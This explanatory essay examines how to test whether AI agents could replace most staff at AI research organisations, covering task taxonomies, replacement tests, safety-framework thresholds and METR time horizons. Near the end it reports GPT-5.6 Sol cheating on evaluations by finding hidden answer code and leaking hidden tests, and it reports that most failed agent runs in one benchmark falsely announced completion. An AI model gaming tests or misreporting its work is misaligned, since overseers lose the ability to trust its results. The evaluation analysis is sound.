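# Can AI replace most of a research organisation's staff? How to test it, and how soon it could happen

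## What the staff of an AI research organisation do

AI research organisations are the companies, institutes and university groups that develop or study AI systems. The best known are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build large language models. Their research staff includes many people whom outsiders would not think of as scientists. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. These companies now give part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. For example, an agent asked to find out why a program crashes might read the code, run it, change a line and run it again, until the program works or the agent has no more fixes to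 try. Some people expect agents to do the work of most of the staff, so that an organisation could keep up its output without them.

Forecasters ask about AI laboratories in particular because AI research improves AI. If AI systems did that research, each improvement could speed up the next. Some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate would then fit into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. Such a runaway speed-up is usually called an intelligence explosion. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho point out in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that it could begin well before AI does all of the research, because AI that only helps researchers would already make them a good deal faster.

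### A list of the work

Denain, Kwon and Ho work at or with Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They wrote their essay because they think forecasters rely too heavily on whatever is easy to measure. Computing power and the length of the programming tasks that an agent can finish are both easy to measure, but neither directly shows how much of a researcher's work AI can do. Finding that out first requires a list of the work.

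Economists who study automation usually take such a list from O\*NET, a US database of the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 jobs. Its nearest entry to a researcher at an AI laboratory is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, from restarting a failed training run to inventing a new way to train models. If agents could do the first but not the second, an economist could not record the difference in O\*NET. The database's builders set out to cover the entire US economy, and they did so before language models arrived.

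The finer list in the essay has over sixty tasks, which the three authors compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. They sort the tasks into six phases of the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has inputs and outputs. The "run" phase, for instance, might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and produce a set of results. Its tasks fall into three groups: monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of processors working, and keeping the service that delivers models to users stable.

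The list splits a task into parts if AI would plausibly take over those parts at very different times. It is also more detailed where a task calls for research judgement (often called taste), such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that judgement. Sorting the tasks by stage of model development was considered but rejected, because a task like writing experiment code would appear in every stage.

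Each task then gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with a lookup, some brainstorming or the polish of a text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
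| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the result |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

A task at level 4 still takes somebody's time. At level 5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes it, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted the scale for an index of its own research work and reported in September 2026 that none of the areas it had measured was at level 5.

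The first ratings are the authors' own opinions, which they call quite subjective. The essay also appeared in a newsletter whose posts, Epoch AI notes, give their authors' views and not the institute's. The ratings are hard to add up, because one task may fill an afternoon a month and another most of an engineer's week. The share of tasks at level 4 or 5 can therefore differ a great deal from the share of working hours those tasks take up, and the hours spent on a task don't determine how much it matters.

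### One experiment from start to finish

A hypothetical but ordinary experiment shows how the phases fit together. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each word of a text with the other words, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A researcher suspects that comparing each word with only some of the others (sparse attention) would reduce the model's quality very little.

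A research lead has to decide whether the idea deserves a trial. She has more proposals than computing power, so approving this one means rejecting another. She gives it two weeks and a block of processors. Decisions like this take few hours. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and concluded that high-level planning took relatively little dedicated time but was crucial to a project's productivity. The pattern may hold in other sciences. Researchers in general spend 7.1% of their working time on ideas and hypotheses and 27.6% on data analysis, according to an Anthropic study reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026).

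The researcher then designs the experiment. He chooses which words the model will compare, which unmodified model to use as a baseline, how large the test models should be and how much loss of quality he would accept. He and an engineer write a specification so that the new mechanism will fit the code everyone else uses.

Research engineers do most of the work of building a trial. They write the code, prepare the dataset and set up the evaluations. They spend much of their time debugging, which means reproducing an error, finding its cause and changing the code. Once the program gives correct answers, it may still be slow. They then have to rework it until it uses the processors efficiently, because otherwise the trial will be a poor guide to costs.

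During the run phase, the engineer submits the training jobs to the cluster, and infrastructure engineers keep the machines working. Someone has to watch the logs, notice if a processor fails, repair or bypass the fault, and restart the job from its last saved state. Owen's interviewees described this monitoring as often repetitive and time-consuming, though it may need high reliability because a missed fault can waste expensive computing time.

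Suppose the sparse model does as well as the ordinary one on short texts but worse on long ones. The researcher has to work out why. The idea may be wrong, the code may have a fault that only shows on long texts, or the test models may have been too small to benefit. He reads through examples of the model's mistakes and asks for one more run to help tell which explanation is right.

At the end he writes a memo and presents the result to the team, and the research lead decides whether to drop the idea or try it at a larger scale. If the idea keeps working, another group of engineers builds it into the training run of one of the company's core models, while others look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI describes its research as a series of steps like these, in which a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

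In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected that over the next five years AI would mainly affect the middle of this sequence, coding and debugging, and would have less effect on forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Agents have improved greatly since then, but OpenAI, which now uses Epoch AI's taxonomy to classify its agents' work, wrote in September 2026 that its people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system.

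This sequence describes how humans do research, however, and Denain, Kwon and Ho caution that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble present research. A list of today's tasks would then miss what mattered. They give the example of memos. Agents that can pass information to one another in some other way may never need to write one, so a low rating on memo-writing would not prevent them from replacing the people who do. New tasks could also appear that are not on any list from 2026. The taxonomy is therefore a good description of what staff do now, but a weaker guide to what an organisation run mostly by agents would have to do.

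### Tasks, jobs and organisations

Restarting the failed training run is a task, or a piece of work with a definite result. The research engineer's job is a bundle of tasks that one person is responsible for. The organisation combines many jobs with computing power, money and a way of making decisions, and produces something that no single job produces, such as a new model.

AI can change each of these without changing the next. The economic literature that Owen reviews treats automation as something that happens to tasks and not to whole occupations. It also separates full automation, in which technology takes over a task entirely, from partial automation, in which workers keep the task and become more productive at it. Three outcomes follow for a research organisation:

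- In assistance, a person still does the task, faster or better than before. Levels 1 to 3 on Epoch AI's scale belong here.
- In automation of tasks, an agent does the task. Level 5 is the clear case, and level 4 comes close but leaves a person to supervise.
- In replacement, the organisation keeps its output after most of its staff have gone and agents do their work.

People can use the same model to assist them or to automate a task. Anthropic found that just over half of conversations on Claude.ai involve assistance, in which the user learns, refines a piece of work or gets feedback. Most use through the company's programming interface is automated.

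AI assistance can make a research organisation about twice as fast without replacing any of its staff. METR examined research at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and found that the company had made roughly two years of progress in one year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Human researchers remained in control throughout, and much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant, though METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

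Agents could take over most of a team's tasks, and change every job in it, without removing any of those jobs. Suppose a team consists of a research lead, a researcher, a research engineer, an infrastructure engineer and a data specialist, each with ten regular tasks. Agents take over eight of each person's tasks, or 40 of the team's 50 (80%). The lead still chooses projects and allocates computing power. The researcher still decides what an experiment should test and what its result means. The research engineer still approves changes to shared code and deals with faults the agents can't fix. The infrastructure engineer still decides when to take machines out of service and negotiates with suppliers. The data specialist still decides which data the company may use and whether it is good enough.

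Anthropic has described a similar shift for property managers, who would spend more of their time negotiating contracts and dealing with stakeholders if AI took over their bookkeeping.

Suppose the ten remaining tasks need 60 of the 200 hours that the team of five used to work each week. The organisation could keep everyone and put the other 140 hours into more experiments. Or it could keep only two people, since 60 hours is one and a half full-time jobs. Agents would do 80% of the tasks in either case. For the smaller team to succeed, two people would have to cover the skills of five, and the agents' work would have to be good enough that checking it did not use up the hours saved. If output held, the organisation would have replaced three of the five people, which is most of the team.

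### Baselines, uplift and the output multiplier

Claims about any of these outcomes need a human baseline, which is the measured result of skilled people on the same task under stated limits of time and resources. For example, if an agent halves the running time of a training script overnight, the result is more impressive if good engineers fail to do the same in a week than if an experienced engineer does it in an hour on the same machine.

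Uplift is how much more a person produces with AI than the same person would without it. It is hard to measure because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so this figure measures what one model adds over the other. Measuring uplift over working without AI would require a third group that had none.

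Speed is also only one way to express uplift. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning the difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The two can rise by different amounts. A researcher with an agent might produce forty charts in the time that four used to take, but have a use for only five of them. She produces charts ten times as fast, but the value of her work rises by far less, because the agent makes it easy to produce charts that were not worth the effort before.

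An organisation's output multiplier is its output per remaining staff member divided by its output per staff member before AI. At 10x, one person produces what ten did before. In the team of five, the multiplier is 2.5x if two people keep up the old output, or if all five stay and produce two and a half times as much as before. Staff have left only in the first case, so anyone claiming that AI has replaced staff needs to give the number of staff and the total output as well as the multiplier.

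## Choosing a test that would show replacement

If a company announces that AI agents could replace 80% of its research staff, it may have tried working without those people, seen agents do well in vacant posts, found that its staff now produce several times as much, or concluded that one employee with agents does the work of five employees without them. A laboratory could meet one of these standards without meeting another.

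### Four tests

In the removal test, an organisation dismisses a stated share of its staff, gives their work to agents and checks whether output falls. This is the only test that shows replacement directly. Companies are unlikely to try it on a large scale, because they could not easily rehire the dismissed researchers. In a milder version, the organisation would put randomly chosen teams on paid leave instead.

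Early results would probably make the agents look more capable than they are. Research projects take months, so much of what an organisation produces soon after dismissing staff comes from work those staff had begun. An overstaffed organisation could also lose a fifth of its people without producing less, even with no help from AI. To rule that out, the organisation would need to compare its results with those of similar teams that lost as many people but got no agents.

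Outsiders can look for staff reductions that happen anyway. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics, including the number and seniority of a company's AI researchers. They treat a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of more automation. But a company may cut jobs to save money, and a fast-growing one may keep hiring while agents take over much of its staff's work. Another metric, the share of research spending that goes on computing power, should rise as agents take over from people, but it would also rise if processors became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them tracks automation perfectly.

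In the substitution test, an agent fills a vacancy and colleagues judge its work. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, made an informal judgement of this kind when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, over a human research intern for most tasks. However, his employer sells the model, and "most tasks" is less than the whole job. The test can also overstate how much of the job the agent has taken over, because the agent depends on the people around it to turn vague requests into clear ones and catch its mistakes. If they spend more time on this than they would have spent on a new colleague, some of the job has moved to them.

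A controlled version would compare agents alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks, another metric that Chan and colleagues propose. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. What they contribute depends on whether the experiment has them only check an agent's work or work alongside it. The result also depends on how skilled the people are and whether the tasks are open-ended or well defined.

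The output test leaves the staff in place and checks whether they now produce several times as much. Nobody loses a job, and companies already collect much of the data. The test can give a false positive if the organisation also bought more processors or lowered its standard for what counts as a result. Even a real fivefold increase may depend on all of the staff, in which case a fifth of them could not maintain the old output.

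The same test can fail to detect that replacement is possible. Imagine a laboratory whose processors are always busy. Agents make its engineers much faster, but the engineers then wait longer for a free machine, so output barely rises. The laboratory might still be able to dismiss many of the engineers without reducing its output.

In the copies test, a laboratory estimates how many colleagues without AI it would take to replace one person who has it. The laboratory can survey its staff, which is cheap but relies on their guesses, or have one person with agents compete against groups of different sizes that don't use AI. The answer depends heavily on the deadline. If an engineer with agents finishes in one day a job that would take her ten days without them, ten colleagues may not be able to finish it in a day, because some steps have to wait for others and the ten have to agree on who does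 what. It might take thirty, or no number might be enough. If the deadline were ten days, one colleague would be enough.

### One laboratory, four verdicts

The following laboratory and its figures are invented. It employs 500 people: 50 research leads, 150 researchers, 250 engineers and 50 data specialists. It measures its output by counting the improvements that pass a fixed set of checks and enter its main model. Before it had AI agents, it adopted 100 improvements a year. It now adopts 200, with the same number of staff and processors. Its director claims that agents could replace 400 of the 500 staff.

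The claim fails the output test. For 100 people to match even the earlier rate of 100 adopted improvements a year, each would have to produce five times as much as before agents, but the staff currently produce only twice as much.

The copies test seems to support the director, but the laboratory ran the comparison only on engineers. On engineering projects with a two-week deadline, one engineer with agents gets as much done as six without. Research leads spend their time choosing between projects, so one lead with agents might get only about as much done as one without.

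The laboratory also leaves 20 engineering posts vacant for six months and gives the work to agents. Colleagues judge the agent at least as good as a typical new hire in 17 of the 20 posts, so the substitution test supports the director too. Each agent needs one day a week of a colleague's time for instructions and checking. That comes to 20 days a week, which 480 people hardly notice. With 400 agents it would come to 400 days a week, or 80% of the 100 remaining people's working time.

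Finally, the laboratory puts 400 people on paid leave for a year. It had been adopting 50 improvements a quarter. It adopts 48 in the first quarter, then 36, 20 and 12. After three months the director could report that output had held. The total for the year is 116, which is more than the 100 adopted in a year before agents but far fewer than the previous year's 200. By the last quarter, output is less than half what it was before the laboratory had any agents, because the old projects have run out and the remaining staff have had little time to start new ones. Whether the removal test supports or refutes the claim therefore depends on when the test stops and which earlier year is used for comparison.

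### Longer work and larger groups

The invented laboratory's agents did well in single posts and on two-week projects, but badly when they had to keep a whole organisation going for a year. That last test changed both the length of the work and the number of people whose work the agents were doing. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a way to separate these two factors in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but Ngo treated it as a matter of degree. He defines a t-AGI as an AI that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at work such as exams and short articles, and a one-day AGI at running scientific experiments or reviewing papers. For a one-month AGI, he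 lists supervising large projects and making new scientific discoveries.

A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. To replace one engineer for a month, an agent would need a t of one month and an n of 1. To replace a team of five on a three-month project, it would need a t of three months and an n of 5. To replace the whole hypothetical laboratory, it would need a t of at least a year and an n of 500.

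One hundred people working for a day provide as much labour as one person working for a hundred days, but they can do different things. The hundred people can check a hundred files at once, and may have skills and knowledge that one person lacks. However, they can't run a week-long experiment, learn from it and design a better one, which one person with a hundred days can do several times. Raising t therefore allows more steps that build on earlier steps, while raising n adds parallel work and a wider range of skills and knowledge, but also requires more coordination.

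AI developers may find it easier to get more parallel work than a larger t, since they can run many copies of an agent when a job splits into separate parts. But the copies have the same blind spots, and somebody still has to combine their work. Ngo gives several reasons why a larger t is hard to achieve. The longer a task goes on, the further a language model gets from the situations covered in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and time, so developers can collect fewer examples.

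He thinks almost any project that takes people longer than a year can be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. That would help agents a great deal, but working out how to split a research problem is often the hardest part of solving it, and is much of what research leads do at a laboratory.

One reader objected that t leaves out what people learned before the timed task began. He had spent a month or two working out the principles of a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), after which he could answer questions about it at once. Ngo replied that the fair comparison was with the month of research, not the quick answers at the end. That makes sense for ranking AI systems, but a laboratory that replaces an engineer with ten years' experience also loses the engineer's ability to answer such questions quickly. An agent that beats a newcomer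 in an eight-hour test may not be able to do the same.

Ngo's standard is much harder to meet than replacement in other respects, because it covers most cognitive tasks, whereas a laboratory only needs agents that can do its own research. It is easier to meet on cost, because Ngo sets no limit on how many copies of the AI run or for how long, so a system could qualify and still be too expensive to use.

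### Definitions in current use

Companies and forecasters have their own names for these levels of ability. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers tasks rather than a job. By its own measurements, OpenAI has now reached the intern goal. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the intern to a layer around the human researchers, in which several agents each take a limited piece of the work.

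The automated researcher is less clearly defined. Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI's Plan*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described it as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes it to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI writes that the system would work under human supervision. One system could fit all three descriptions, since human researchers also choose questions and report to a manager. But an agent that chose its own questions could take over part of the research lead's job, while one that only delivered the projects it was given would not. None of the descriptions includes a success rate, a cost or a number of staff.

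The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the AI capabilities that call for stronger precautions, contain thresholds that are closer to replacement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. As an early check, Anthropic tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because a model that could not do them was clearly below both thresholds.

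That check became less useful as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. It could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of the automation of research. The new rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem likely to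 lead to further acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Readers of the February version could have taken the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, but Anthropic ruled that out in April. The July version also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, the threshold has not been reached, even though AI has doubled the speed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

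The two routes are independent. A company could replace all of its researchers and progress no faster than before, or double its speed with all of them still at work. Only the first route is about replacement, and a company could qualify by it without dismissing anyone, because it depends on what the models could do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if the company makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The first version, from 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy.

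The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for automation and one for acceleration. The automation threshold is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI, at a comparable total cost. The acceleration threshold is AI progress substantially faster than in the past. An earlier version gave a doubling of the pace as an example.

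Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, use the term "automated coder" for AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. They compare it with human coders working without AI. Today's coders use AI, so a project could reach this milestone and still slow down if it dismissed its coders.

| Definition | Level | Human supervision allowed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
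| Research intern (OpenAI) | Part of one employee's job | Yes, people direct the work | Completes well-defined tasks, some of them several days long |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Employee | Yes | Delivers larger projects, with no figure attached |
| "High" (OpenAI, 2025) | Employee | Yes, the AI is an assistant | Helps each researcher as much as a strong engineer would |
| "Critical" (OpenAI, 2025) | Employee or organisation | Not specified | Superhuman research scientist, or five times the speed of 2024 |
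| Entry-level researcher (Anthropic, 2025) | Employee | Not specified | Does all of the job |
| Full substitution (Anthropic, 2026) | Organisation | Not specified | Could do the work of all research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Doubled progress (Anthropic, 2026) | Organisation | Yes | Two years of progress in one, with more acceleration likely |
| Automation (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Team | Not specified | Does all the work of any AI research team at comparable cost |
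| Acceleration (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Organisation | Yes | Progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Automated coder (AI Futures) | All coders in an organisation | Yes, by staff who don't code | Matches human coders who have no AI |

Companies change these texts often. Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so anyone who reports that a model has crossed a threshold needs to say which version the threshold comes from.

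### What a usable claim has to fix

The director of the invented laboratory could have made a claim that someone else could check. For example, she could have said that 100 of the 500 staff (40 research leads, 30 researchers and 30 engineers) would adopt at least 50 improvements a quarter for two years, using the same processors and no outside contractors.

This version specifies what share of staff the laboratory would lose and from which roles. The roles matter because losing 80% of the engineers would leave everyone who chooses the projects, whereas losing 80% of every group would not. This version also specifies the output, including the checks that an improvement has to pass, and a period long enough for the old projects to run out. The laboratory now produces 50 improvements a quarter. To match its output before it used agents, the director would only have to promise 25.

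She would still need to say how much supervision the agents get. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of the actions their AI systems may take, with the level of human approval each one requires. The director could attach such a list to her claim, showing, for example, that agents may start small experiments on their own but need a research lead's approval for a large training run. Without the list, the laboratory could keep its output up by letting agents act unchecked, and nobody would know until something went wrong.

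The last item is cost. If the 400 people who leave cost the laboratory $200 million a year, agents of comparable cost would also cost about $200 million a year. Agents within a factor of five of that cost could cost up to $1 billion a year, enough to keep all 400 people and hire another 1,600 like them.

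## Comparing an AI agent with one employee

A laboratory can test whether one agent could replace one person before it tests whether agents could replace 400 people. In the invented laboratory, colleagues gave their opinions of the agents that had filled vacant posts. A controlled comparison takes more work, because the laboratory has to give an agent and several skilled people the same tasks under the same limits and measure their performance.

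### How to run the comparison

To compare an agent with a research engineer, the laboratory first samples tasks from the job. For example, it could list everything its engineers worked on over the past three months and draw 60 tasks at random, giving more weight to the kinds of work that take up more hours. A manager who chose the tasks by hand would probably favour ones that are easy to describe and score, and agents tend to do best on those. A random draw also includes awkward tasks, such as finding out why another team has stopped using a shared tool. If nobody can turn such a task into a fair test, the laboratory should report that it left the task out, since the final score won't cover that part of the job.

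Skilled people then do the tasks while the laboratory times them. The laboratory should report separate results for people who already know its code and people who don't. It should also record people's failures, because an agent that fails a task may still be as good as an engineer if half the engineers fail it too.

The people and the agent should get the same files, tools and instructions, which the report of the results should describe. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) explain in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* why this matters for any benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. A score is little evidence of whether the agent could have found the right documents if the test supplied them, or whether it could have worked out what its colleagues needed if the test specified the form of the answer.

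The agent's budget should also match the employee's. Hours are difficult to match because an agent can make ten attempts at once, so it is usually better to match money. At $150 an hour, an engineer's eight-hour task costs $1,200, so the agent could spend the same amount on model fees. Both should have the same computing power for their experiments, because otherwise the one with more processors may win for that reason alone.

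Experts then score the results without knowing which came from a person. They should try to use each result as a colleague would. For code, that means adding it to the shared codebase, running it on the cluster and asking another engineer to change it.

Finally, the laboratory reports reliability and cost as well as the average score. An agent could average 70% by doing 70% of every task, or by doing seven tasks in ten perfectly and ruining the other three. Repeating a task helps show how consistent an agent is. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

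It also matters whether anyone can tell that the agent has failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best agents finished 20. In the part of the study that examined how runs ended, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The models were older than the best ones available by the autumn of 2026, but an employer would want to know what share of failed runs end this way for any agent it planned to use.

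### METR's time horizon

METR has made the best-known comparison between agents and skilled people, though it covers software tasks in general and not one particular job. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare over time. Agents soon get nearly everything right, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores have no clear relation to the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR gets round this by using the time a human expert needs as a common scale of difficulty. The method has five steps:

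1. METR collects tasks that take people anything from a second to many hours. The original set combined 66 very short tasks with two existing benchmarks of longer ones.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR uses their times to set the length of each one.
3. The agent attempts the same tasks, and METR calculates its success rate on each.
4. METR fits a curve to these rates, which estimates the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
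5. METR finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and h is the 50% horizon. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever b is. The larger b is, the more sharply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer than h. If b is very large, the agent completes almost every task shorter than h and almost none that are longer, whereas if b is small, it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

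To calculate b, we need a second point on the curve. We can use an illustrative agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The 16 hours come from METR's result for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model's real horizon may have been longer, because Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure.

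Putting 3.1 hours and 80% into the formula gives (3.1/16)^b = 0.25, so b is about 0.85. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 95% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The agent itself might take 40 minutes or a week, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for two days. The agent would also fail at many shorter tasks, including more than a third of those that take an engineer a full working day. A manager who wanted it to succeed 19 times out of 20 could only give it tasks that take a person up to about half an hour, which is its 95% horizon.

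### What a horizon means for a week's work

An engineer might do five eight-hour tasks in a week. If the agent has a 64% chance of success on each, and the results are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.64^5, or about 11%. On average it would complete about three. To have a 90% chance of completing all five, it would need a success rate of about 98% on each. On this curve, it reaches that rate only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

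The same agent has a 32% chance of completing a single 40-hour task, which is higher than its chance of completing all five eight-hour tasks, although the amount of work is the same. The calculation for the five tasks assumes that the agent never goes back to fix a failed task. In one long task, it may discover on Thursday that Monday's code was wrong and fix it.

However, the results of the five tasks may not be independent. A success rate of 64% could mean that the agent has a 64% chance on every eight-hour task, or that it always completes 64% of them and never completes the rest. In the second case, if an engineer's five tasks were all of one kind, the agent would complete all of them or none. The laboratory could learn which kinds of task the agent completes dependably, give it those, and keep some engineers for the others.

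If success is mostly luck, the laboratory could let the agent try again. Two independent attempts at each task give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, which raises the chance of completing all five tasks from 11% to about 50%. This only works if the laboratory can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can often check this when the task is to make code faster, but it may take an engineer to judge an explanation of a strange experimental result.

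Whether an agent saves money can depend on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an attempt at an eight-hour task costs $100 in model fees, and an engineer paid $150 an hour needs one hour to check it. Each attempt then costs $250. With a 64% success rate, a usable result costs about $390 on average, compared with $1,200 if the engineer does the task herself. If checking takes five hours, each attempt costs $850 and a usable result costs about $1,330, which is more than paying the engineer to do the task.

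### How far to trust the figures

METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, but Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set.

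The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore lists the old and new task sets separately, and horizons from one shouldn't be compared with horizons from the other.

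The human times also have problems. According to the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, people had a limit of eight hours, and METR counted only the times of those who succeeded. The agents had no time limit. These choices could bias the result in opposite directions. Leaving out the people who gave up makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical expert, which makes the agent's horizon too short. Giving the agent unlimited time makes its horizon longer than it would be if agent and human had the same budget, as an employer would want. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the times came from a very small and unrepresentative group, largely peers of METR's own staff. This is a serious weakness when comparing an agent with a particular employee, but it matters less when comparing two agents, because both are measured against the same human times.

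METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The horizon that METR (2026) calculated depends on how such attempts count:

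| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. An agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure could make the horizon too short. Counting these attempts as successes credits the agent with work it did not do and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The wording of the instructions can also affect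 how often a model cheats. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

METR has since added longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, the agent in the 16-hour example is already behind the best ones. But the times for the added tasks are partly estimates of how long people would take, and a model that can finish a task may not finish it every time.

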